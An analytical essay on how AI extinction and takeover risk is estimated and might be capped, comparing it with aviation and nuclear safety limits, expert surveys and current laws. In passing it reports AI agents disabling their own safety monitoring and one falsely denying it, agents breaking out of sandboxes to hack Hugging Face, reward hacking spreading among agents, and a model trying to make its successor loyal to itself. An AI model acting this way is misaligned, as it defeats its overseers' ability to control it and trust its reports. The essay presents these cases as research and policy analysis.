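AI models have improved a great deal since then. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. LeCun can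 reply that these are mostly software tasks, and that understanding the physical world is a different problem. But a fairer date for the comparison may now be the late 1930s, when engineers had working jet engines but had never put one in an airliner.

The rest of the argument is about method. Aviation reached today's safety record through trial and error that killed thousands of passengers, as TIME pointed out in a note added to LeCun's answer. Fortune (2025) reports a study by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, which found that a passenger's risk of dying per boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Each halving of the risk took about a decade of flights, crashes and investigations.

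### A plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing

The pessimists' question spread through a *New York Times* essay of March 2023 by the historian Yuval Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. In the opening, which Lohre reproduces in *Living with Artificial Intelligence, Great read about our future*, they ask readers to imagine that half the engineers who built a plane give it a 10 percent chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. They then write that half of the over 700 leading researchers asked about future AI risk in a 2022 survey put the chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 10 percent or more. The question is still popular, and BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026) asked it again on 30 November in *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*.

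The survey is the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group. It was sent to about 4,271 people who had published at two major machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. The famous result is the median answer of 10 percent to a question about the chance that humans would be unable to control advanced AI and that this would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. A broader question, about extinction or disempowerment from AI for any reason, had a median of 5 percent. The broader outcome cannot be less likely than the narrower one, but different people answered the two questions. AI Impacts suggests that the difference came from chance, or from people finding a more specific story more believable.

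Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, reports that only 162 people answered the survey question behind this claim, and that 81 of them gave 10 percent or more. Sundin's description of this as a 4 percent response rate is misleading. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that each question goes to a random group of respondents, so most of the others never saw this one. The sampling error for 162 random answers is about 8 percentage points either way.

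A bigger doubt is that 83 percent of researchers never replied, and worried people may have been more willing to take part. Grace has better evidence on this from the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The invitation did not mention risk, and people who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5 percent. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, van Erven also criticizes the questions for not specifying what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist.

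The essay therefore overstated how many researchers had answered, and it used the question with the higher median. A more careful version would say that the typical respondent gave 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Either would be an extremely high risk for a plane. At the 2018–2022 rate, a passenger would have to take about 1.4 million flights to face a 10 percent risk of dying, or nearly 400 a day for ten years.

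An engineer who gave a plane a 10 percent chance of crashing would have reasons that other engineers could check, such as a cracked wing or a failed test. Sundin objected in 2023 that superintelligent AI did not exist, even as a blueprint, and compared asking AI researchers about it to asking the Wright brothers in 1903 about the dangers of a jumbo jet. The brothers could have imagined such an aircraft, but their guess about its safety would have been of very little use.

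The plane question also leaves out the benefits that might justify the risk. AI Impacts asked respondents to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task. On average they gave 24 percent to an "extremely good" outcome and 14 percent to an "extremely bad" one. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases might accept a higher risk than anyone would take for a holiday. But nobody can opt out of a danger to everyone the way a passenger can decide not to fly. The plane question is therefore more useful as an objection about consent than as evidence about the size of the risk.

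### What "over 10 percent" measures

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon called their safety work inadequate given the competitive pressure, though not fake. Coxon also said that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

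Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 10 percent chance amounts to 820 million expected deaths.

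Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that influential people had given similar figures for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, has estimated the risk of extinction from AI at 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20 percent. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists a much wider range of estimates, from "more than zero" by Sam Altman of OpenAI to over 95 percent by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

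Shendruk calls such a number "a hunch with a percent sign". The odds of dying in a plane crash come from a century of records, but nobody has measured or calculated anything to produce Hubinger's figure. Shendruk quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters of extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models to make their guesses better than anyone else's. Shendruk thinks averaging the guesses does not help, because it only combines many baseless numbers into one. In a forecasting exercise in late 2022, 169 experts on AI and on forecasting gave chances of extinction by 2100 that ranged from 0 to about 75 percent. The highest median for any group was 4.75 percent.

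These numbers are degrees of belief, which can be well or badly supported. Shendruk is right that they are not frequencies. Hubinger's post gave one reason, the missing plan, but no calculation. People who have seen much of the same evidence give widely different estimates, probably more because they disagree over a few arguments than because they have different data.

A lack of data counts equally against very low estimates. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun says he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, but nobody has measured that risk at zero either. Grace adds that governments have to guess, because a decision to rush or regulate a technology is a bet on how dangerous it is. Grace regards the survey answers as rough guesses, useful mainly for disproving the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about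 extinction.

An estimate also needs a clear outcome and a clear period. Shendruk restates Hubinger's figure as a risk "by 2030", which would make the yearly risk more than twice as high as Hubinger's "decade" implies. Percentages from a larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), are even easier to misread. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds and could see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments took no extra precautions. The average for "dangerous capabilities" was 21.5 percent.

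"Catastrophic" covered outcomes less severe than extinction, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy around the world. At $10 million a life, a million deaths equal a loss of $10 trillion, which is 100 times the financial threshold, and a single hurricane can cost $100 billion. If 18 separate and independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent. But the categories overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon, for instance, could belong to both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

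Saeri and colleagues warn in their notes that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10 percent. The ranking is more useful than the percentages. Five risks, including dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power, stayed above 10 percent even when the experts assumed practical safeguards.

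### Which past cases resemble advanced AI?

The risk can be estimated from history instead of guessed. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects reference classes for the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) and estimates how often each has led to disaster. The table gives the estimates for a 50-year period.

| Reference class | What the percentage describes | Range | Weighted average |
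|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that such an invention causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products such as cars and medicines | Share with a serious defect | near 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
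| Known threats, such as asteroids and supernovas | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |

The highest average, about 550 million expected deaths in the first row, is more than 1,200 times the lowest, about 440,000 in the last row. Both rows describe real events or published estimates, so the difference comes almost entirely from the choice of what to compare AI with.

There are reasons for and against each choice. Large animals died out soon after humans reached their habitats, which fits the worry that a more intelligent newcomer takes what others need. But the biological causes of those extinctions may have little to do with AI. Asteroids are among the things people have plausibly feared would end humanity, but they cannot plan. Freitas-Groff thinks AI could be more dangerous than a natural accident because it could plan.

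Even the class of earlier inventions, where AI seems to fit best, depends on a choice that history cannot settle. No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate comes from a prior belief and a count. With the prior that Freitas-Groff used, the chance that the next threatening invention causes extinction, after n harmless ones, is:

0.5 / (n + 1)

The estimate is 4.5 percent if we count 10 threatening inventions so far, but 0.5 percent if we divide the same history more finely and count 100. A prior that treats every rate as equally likely would give 8.3 percent after 10 inventions. Like every record of human survival, the count also can't include a failure, because nobody would have been left to record it.

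Freitas-Groff combined the classes in different ways and got chances of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03 to 4 percent. Hubinger's estimate is above those averages and covers a much shorter period, so defending it requires arguments specific to AI, such as the missing plan. LeCun's lack of concern also requires such arguments, because even a 1 in 10,000 chance would mean 820,000 expected deaths.

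Critics call this method "reference-class tennis" because each side can answer one class with another. Freitas-Groff replies that the method still shows which comparison a person must rely on to get a high or low number, and calls the results a starting point, not the final word. The reference classes also suggest that humans are more likely to lose control than to die out. Freitas-Groff estimates that AI would end up controlling between 5 and 60 percent of the resources now available to people.

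### Everyday harms and a loss of control

Even a well-chosen reference class gives a reliable rate only if it meets the seven conditions for using one field's record in another. Whether it meets them depends on the kind of AI harm. The first kind is everyday harm, such as scams, bad advice and crashes by driverless cars. The second is a loss of control over advanced AI, which would be a single worldwide event in which AI systems acted against people's wishes and nobody could stop them.

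Everyday uses of AI provide many comparable cases. The AI Incident Database, a public register, has collected more than 1,600 reports of harm or near harm, according to Shendruk, including a deepfake scam that cost an 86-year-old woman nearly $1 million. The total is not an accident rate, because nobody has divided it by the number of times people used AI. AI companies can estimate a rate from their own records. Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, reports that OpenAI scanned "tens of millions" of records of its coding agents at work and found no high-severity incidents. If it scanned 20 million, the rule of three puts the rate below about 1 in 7 million, provided the scan would have caught every case. The rule gives no upper bound for a loss of control because, as far as anyone knows, nobody has yet run a system that could cause one,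 so there are no trials to divide by.

The design and use of AI systems change quickly. At the rate METR reports, the length of tasks models can handle grows about tenfold in a year, so one year's accident record mostly covers systems weaker than the next year's. Agents also differ in what people let them do. Newport argues that the danger comes from one narrow type, which has hacking tools, few restrictions and several days to work without supervision. The clean record of ordinary coding agents hardly applies to that type. Newport thinks companies could stop developing it with almost no effect on their revenue.

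Failures are not independent either, because many copies of one model share its flaws, as a fleet of driverless cars shares its software, and agents can learn bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheating accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

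Suppose one agent does a job and a second checks it. If each has an independent 2 percent chance of cheating, both will cheat on 1 job in 2,500. But if the checker cheats 44 percent of the time when the first agent does, both will cheat on about 1 job in 114. A developer who multiplied the separate rates would underestimate the risk, as would an engineer who treated two pumps as independent when they shared a tank.

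The two kinds of harm differ most clearly in the size of the loss. A scam or a car crash does limited harm, and somebody survives to investigate it. If a loss of control over AI killed everyone, nobody could investigate it. If it left people alive but permanently powerless, they might understand exactly what had gone wrong and be unable to correct it.

People also have to notice a failure before they can learn from it. The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers who submit cases that are already public, so it misses many. Developers see more, but they choose what to publish. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Unlike aircraft, AI agents can also weaken the systems that monitor them. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents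 had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied having done so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

Scammers and hackers already adapt to safeguards. It is harder to say whether an advanced AI system could itself become an opponent. LeCun's argument on this question does not depend on the turbojet comparison. He told TIME that intelligence does not bring a wish to take over. In his view, the desire to dominate belongs to hierarchical social species such as humans, while orangutans are clever but lack it.

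The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that no such desire is needed. A capable system will tend to protect itself and acquire resources because this helps it complete whatever task it has. When AI Impacts put Russell's argument to researchers in 2022, 58 percent called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. Gowers used to argue that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill us, but he now considers this a first objection that has well-known answers.

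In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. LeCun told Forlini that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were badly designed. He may well be right, but this is also close to what Russell predicted, since the agents did not need a wish to dominate anyone to break through a barrier in the way of their task.

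### Will small failures teach enough?

Developers can bring everyday harms under control much as LeCun expects, by counting them, correcting their causes and checking whether the rate falls. The argument over a loss of control is about whether smaller failures will come first and whether people will learn from them how to prevent it.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the main reason to expect that AI failures will mostly be limited and spread over many years, as they were in aviation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the largest effects on society to take decades. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control, with more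 and more jobs consisting of supervising AI. They reject the idea of a sudden jump to superintelligence, and they think superintelligence as usually described is an incoherent concept.

On this view, METR's results are weaker evidence of danger than they seem, because a model's ability can double long before a hospital or a power company trusts it with anything important. But slow adoption doesn't protect people from systems that developers run internally, and a developer can use a very capable system for its own research long before most businesses have adopted the previous one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were supposed to be confined to OpenAI's sandboxes.

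Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the opposite case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers may run thousands of experiments, but only on systems too weak to take over. What they learn must then work the first time on a system strong enough to take over, because nobody would be left to correct a failure.

LeCun replies that nobody would switch on such a system without testing it, but this does not address Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. They also expect tests, but doubt that testing a system that cannot take over shows how one that could take over would behave. Aviation has had a milder form of this problem, since pressure tests missed the weakness that destroyed two Comet airliners.

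Both sides can be partly right. Suppose the first system able to take over would have 20 hidden flaws, each with an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster would be 64 percent. If experience with weaker systems removes 18 of the flaws, the chance falls to about 10 percent. An aircraft manufacturer would find the last two flaws through accidents, but if the first AI accident would kill everyone, running the system carries about a 10 percent risk of human extinction.

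The result depends on how many flaws appear early and whether the corrections still work on stronger systems. So far, small failures have come first, and OpenAI published at least 19 of them, which is how refinement should begin. But Vaid found that rejecting a teammate's cheating did little to stop other agents from copying it, and that the cheating carried over to new tasks. LeCun's point that the incidents were preventable is only partly reassuring, since the faults of the 737 MAX were preventable too, and Boeing did not prevent the second crash.

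Aviation also had time to learn from its failures. Military aircraft used composite materials and computer-controlled flight for decades before airliner manufacturers adopted them. Jet engines were adopted faster, but they had still powered fighters for about eight years before the first jet airliner entered service in 1952. An airliner's design also changed little while investigators studied its crashes. AI developers could work more like this by testing each generation for longer and holding back the next until they understood the last one's failures. Coxon complained that competition stops them. LeCun's comparison would be much stronger if AI companies introduced new technology as slowly as aircraft manufacturers did.

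Acting on the one-try argument would do harm if the argument is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient to many kinds of failure. They say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to estimate probabilities, so someone could accept their forecast as the most reasonable single guess about the future and still think there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of AI.

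## Numerical limits on the risk from AI

The FAA requires aircraft manufacturers to keep the probability of a catastrophic failure to about one in a billion per flight hour. The equivalent for AI would be a risk limit, which sets the highest acceptable probability for a given level of harm. For example, a government might rule that a company's models must not add more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people.

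AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require certain safeguards once a model can do a certain thing. For instance, if a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, the company must block such requests and protect the model from theft. The company can test whether a model has crossed this threshold, but testing can't show whether the risk is within the limit, because the risk also depends on how many people would try to make the virus and what would stop them.

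### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that a company first set risk limits, then use them to help choose its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to go ahead.

Suppose that 100 people a year would use a model to attempt an attack. None of them could succeed without it, but with its help each has a 1 in 10,000 chance:

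100 × 1/10,000 = 1/100 a year

That is ten times the limit of 1 in 1,000, so the company needs safeguards that stop at least nine attempts in ten. Without safeguards, the model would be acceptable only if it gave each attacker no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance. The company could then ask biologists which laboratory skills a model would have to teach to raise an attacker's chance to that level, and use their answer as its capability threshold.

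Koessler and colleagues consider risk limits more principled, because a capability matters only for the harm it could lead to. But they don't rely on risk estimates directly, because nobody can yet make them reliably. For example, if 1,000 people would attempt an attack instead of 100, the safeguards would have to stop 99 attempts in 100. A capability threshold based on the wrong guess would also be wrong, but the company could at least tell whether a model had crossed it. They would give risk estimates a more direct role if the estimates became more reliable, and they think regulators should ultimately set the limits.

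*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses established standards as its guide. Under these standards, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses any particular danger. A company that starts from a list of alarming capabilities has also made a judgement about acceptable risk, but outsiders can't see that judgement. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI safety frameworks therefore fail to answer "How safe is safe enough?"

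### Russell's ceiling and Tegmark's constant

Stuart Russell said in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in December 2025 that the human race would accept a risk of extinction "closer to 1 in 100 million per year" (quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*). With 8.2 billion people alive, that is 82 expected deaths a year.

Russell based this ceiling on the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. It matches the upper end of Lewis's range for a "planet killer". But people live with the risk from asteroids because they have no choice, and governments pay astronomers to look for ways to reduce it. Tolerating a natural danger does not show that people would let a company add another of the same size. Kent's ceiling, derived from nuclear waste policy, is at least 10 million times stricter than Russell's.

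Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell wants developers to prove that the risk of losing control is below a set limit before releasing a system. Some chief executives put the risk of extinction near 1 in 10, so Russell calculates that the industry exceeds the limit by a factor of 10 million. His calculation compares a total risk with a yearly limit. If the 1 in 10 covers a decade, the yearly risk is about 1 in 100, and the gap is a factor of one million. Russell also said that people accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a nuclear meltdown, but the American regulator's working limit for core damage is 100 times higher, and the actual worldwide rate has been higher still.

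No existing method could show that a company met Russell's ceiling. By the rule of three, showing it from the accident record would take 300 million years without a catastrophe. A developer would instead have to argue from the system's design, and Russell testified that estimating the risk is very difficult, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. For now, the ceiling would therefore act as a ban. Russell seems content with that, since he said that making the systems more capable "doesn't seem like a sensible move" given current understanding. According to NDTV, he has asked governments to set a separate acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

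The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that developers calculate the Compton constant, which is the probability that people will lose control of superintelligent AI. He did not say how low this probability must be. He named the constant after Arthur Compton because of the story about the first atomic bomb test.

In 2025 Tegmark's group at MIT tried to work out how to measure such a probability. They had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in four games, and rated the models with the kind of scoring used for chess players. They then calculated what would happen if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which supervised a stronger one still, up to a system rated 400 points above the first. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about ten times as much.

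| Game | Chance that supervision succeeds |
|---|---|
| Judging which side of a debate is right | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden impostor in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Spotting a deliberate flaw in computer code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, so the debate result is worse than it looks. Tegmark's group calls the games simplified, and they told the models to deceive, so these figures are not estimates of the Compton constant, but they suggest that it could be very high unless supervision improves. A developer could use similar tests to compare methods of supervision, but success in a game would not show that a method could control a superintelligent system.

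Tegmark's group also considered what happens if developers take the risk repeatedly. If p is the chance of losing control each time and τ is the time between attempts, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after:

τ × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

If companies build a new system every six months and each carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe reaches 50 percent in about three years and four months. With a 1 percent risk, it takes about 34 years. The risk may vary between systems, but the calculation shows why a limit on the risk per system is incomplete without a limit on how many systems companies build.

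### What companies and governments use now

Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies typically set capability thresholds for assisting with biological and chemical weapons, for cyberattacks and for acting autonomously. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that company frameworks still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. It recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and restore the pause commitments it had weakened in the third version of its policy.

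Some companies also consider marginal risk, meaning how much their model adds to existing danger. This is reasonable up to a point. If anyone can find the same instructions in a library, withholding a model gives up its benefits without making people safer. But the result depends on what the company compares its model with, and Koessler and colleagues point out that the right baseline is often unclear.

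Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack is 1 percent, and a company may release any model that raises the existing risk by no more than a tenth. After ten releases that each use the whole allowance, the risk is 2.6 percent, even though every model met the limit. Competition creates a similar problem. If either of two companies' models would raise the risk from 1 to 3 percent, and the second adds nothing once the first is available, each company can say that its own model adds no risk because the other company's model is available. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

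In the European Union, companies can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Companies define tiers of risk by what their models can do, may add risk estimates, and must judge the risk acceptable before going ahead. But the code sets no maximum probability for a catastrophe. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under the Act since August 2026.

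California's law, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. The law does not specify how probable such an incident may be, so it supplies only the severity half of a risk limit. Like the FAA's most severe category, it puts an accident with 51 deaths in the same class as the end of humanity.

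The California definition uses a version of marginal risk by excluding information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form. But the other source can't be an AI model of the same general kind, so a company can't use a rival's dangerous model as its baseline for this exclusion.

New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. Neither state's law limits how much risk companies may take. Both mainly require companies to publish their safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that new laws increasingly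 use companies' own frameworks to hold them to account, so a vague framework also weakens the law.

There is no numerical limit at the federal level either. OpenAI proposed a federal framework in 2026, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal described how to override state laws in much more detail than how to measure risk, define thresholds or create institutions to assess them. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan (2026) explains in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI.

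### A cap of about 1 percent a month

In August 2026 a group that forecasts AI progress proposed a limit that a government might actually be able to apply. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes it as follows:

1. Independent assessors receive the same access to each leading AI company as its employees.
2. They estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period will lead to an irreversible AI takeover.
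3. The government takes a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company.
4. Any company above the cap has to reduce its risk, for example by slowing down, monitoring its models more closely or withdrawing one of them.

In the group's example, companies working at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75 percent chance of a takeover on the way. Assessments and a cap reduce that chance to about 40 percent. The group says that with three companies, this means an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month. It is very unsure of these numbers and gives them only as an illustration.

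The table shows the monthly figures, assuming that the three companies' risks are equal, constant and independent.

| Case | Duration | Average risk per company per month | Total chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18 months | 2.5% | 75% |
| Risk reduced, no delay | 18 months | 0.9% | 40% |
| Risk reduced, with a year's delay | 30 months | 0.6% | 40% |
| All three exactly at a 1% cap | 18 months | 1% | 42% |
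| All three exactly at a 1% cap, with a year's delay | 30 months | 1% | 60% |

A monthly cap therefore does not limit the total risk. If companies slow down to satisfy the assessors but stay just under the cap for another year, much of the benefit disappears. The group expects the risk to be lower at first and higher later, so the cap in the final months would have to be above the monthly average, and the government would have to track the running total.

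Even the intended result would allow a 2 in 5 chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future, and possibly dies out. If a takeover killed everyone, a 1 percent risk would amount to 82 million expected deaths per company per month. Three companies at the 1 percent limit would create a yearly risk of about 30 percent, which is 30 million times Russell's limit. The AI Futures Project calls the 1 percent limit "enormously high" and contrasts it with the FAA's limit for aircraft.

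The group chose a cap of 40 percent because it thought the United States could meet it alone without falling behind China. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The group based the cap on what it judged achievable and does not suggest that people would find the risk acceptable in any ordinary sense. If China adopted similar rules, the United States could lower the cap. An international agreement might provide years or decades instead of one year.

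The main alternative is to limit how companies use their computing power. They might have to use 70 percent of it to serve customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving 5 percent for improving their models. Auditors could check these shares more easily than a probability. But fixed shares would add most of the extra time early, when AI is less capable. The group would rather have that time near the end, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research.

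A risk cap would also reward precautions other than delay. Suppose a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model instead of to people. Under a computing limit, the company could keep using the model as long as it stayed within its computing shares. A risk cap would give the company a reason to withdraw the model and to choose designs that cost more to run but are easier to monitor. It would also let a company with strong evidence of safety move faster.

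Gan uses the same example in a mathematical model, treating the 75 and 40 percent as assumptions about a scenario, not as estimates. If the risk at full speed is instead 25 percent, a cap with the same proportional effect on the underlying hazard leaves a 10 percent risk. In the main version of the model, the best common limit on the share of computing power used for research, with a year's delay, leaves a 47 percent risk. That is much lower than 75 percent but higher than 40, though the comparison is loose because the 40 percent is an input to the model and the 47 percent is a result. Gan also finds that one company slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds all companies, which is a reason for a government to set the limit.

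The AI Futures Project recommends starting with simpler measures because a risk cap needs more preparation and could easily go wrong. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. A cap on near-term risk might also do little to encourage research that produces results only years later. It is also unclear when a takeover has happened. A billion deaths would be unmistakable but far too late to act on, while a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the data centre would come earlier but is harder to define.

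The choice of weights could decide whether a company passes. If three assessors estimate monthly risks of 0.2, 0.8 and 4 percent, the simple average is 1.7 percent and the company fails. If the highest estimate gets a tenth of the weight and the other two share the rest equally, the average is 0.85 percent and the company passes.

### Imperfect numbers and false assurance

Experts from the nuclear, aviation and AI industries discussed this problem at a workshop at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. The OECD's summary of the workshop, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reports that some doubted whether AI should copy the precise limits used for aircraft and reactors, because AI systems are new and keep changing, there is little data on past incidents, and one system can do so many things that its risks are hard to estimate. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people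 began discussing limits for it.

Nuclear history gives each side some support. The Reactor Safety Study helped engineers find weaknesses before reactors had much of a record, but even with that early start, its estimate of how often core melts would happen was not accurate.

A precise limit can also give people more confidence than the evidence justifies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) examines safety cases for AI, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan warn in it that AI developers risk producing "paper safety", documents that merely approve a decision already made. They think much of the work so far tries to show that a finished model does nothing dangerous in tests. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers reduced the dangers throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do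 not crash".

This is a strong objection to a limit that a company checks only once, just before release. It does not rule out limits, since setting an acceptable level of risk is part of the engineering practice that Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to adopt. Some people at the OECD workshop worried instead that a probability can look like a technical finding and hide the value judgement behind it. But leaving out the number also hides that judgement, because someone still has to decide that a model is safe enough.

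Numbers are most useful when they show why people disagree. Suppose two assessors agree that there is a 10 percent chance in a given month that a model will try to escape its developer's control. One thinks monitoring would stop 98 attempts in 100, which gives a 0.2 percent risk of escape. The other thinks it would stop 60, which gives 4 percent. If both had written only that the risk was "low" or "serious", readers could not have seen that they disagreed about the monitoring. The developer can investigate that disagreement by staging 100 escape attempts and counting how many its monitoring stops, although the result might mislead if the model behaves differently in a staged attempt.

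Such an estimate is harder to trust when the limit is stricter. Suppose 1 safety argument in 1,000 has a serious flaw. To meet Russell's ceiling, the yearly risk in the flawed cases would have to be below 1 in 100,000, and nobody has evidence for that. A 1 percent monthly cap is less sensitive to mistakes. If 1 argument in 10 were flawed, and the monthly risk in those cases were 5 percent, the flaws would add only half a percentage point to the overall monthly risk. Assessors are therefore more likely to judge correctly whether a company meets the looser limit, but that limit accepts a risk that almost nobody would call safe.

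Assessors can't check even the looser limit by waiting for takeovers. Three companies would have to go more than eight years without a takeover before the rule of three supported a 1 percent monthly cap. Assessors instead need data on precursors, such as failed escapes and breaches of other organisations' systems, so they need companies to report them. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the European duty to report has important gaps and that American state laws may be poorly suited to incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. METR already collects information from several companies for a report on the risks of their most advanced systems. The AI Futures Project's cap would require quantitative estimates, but the group notes that METR's report gives none.
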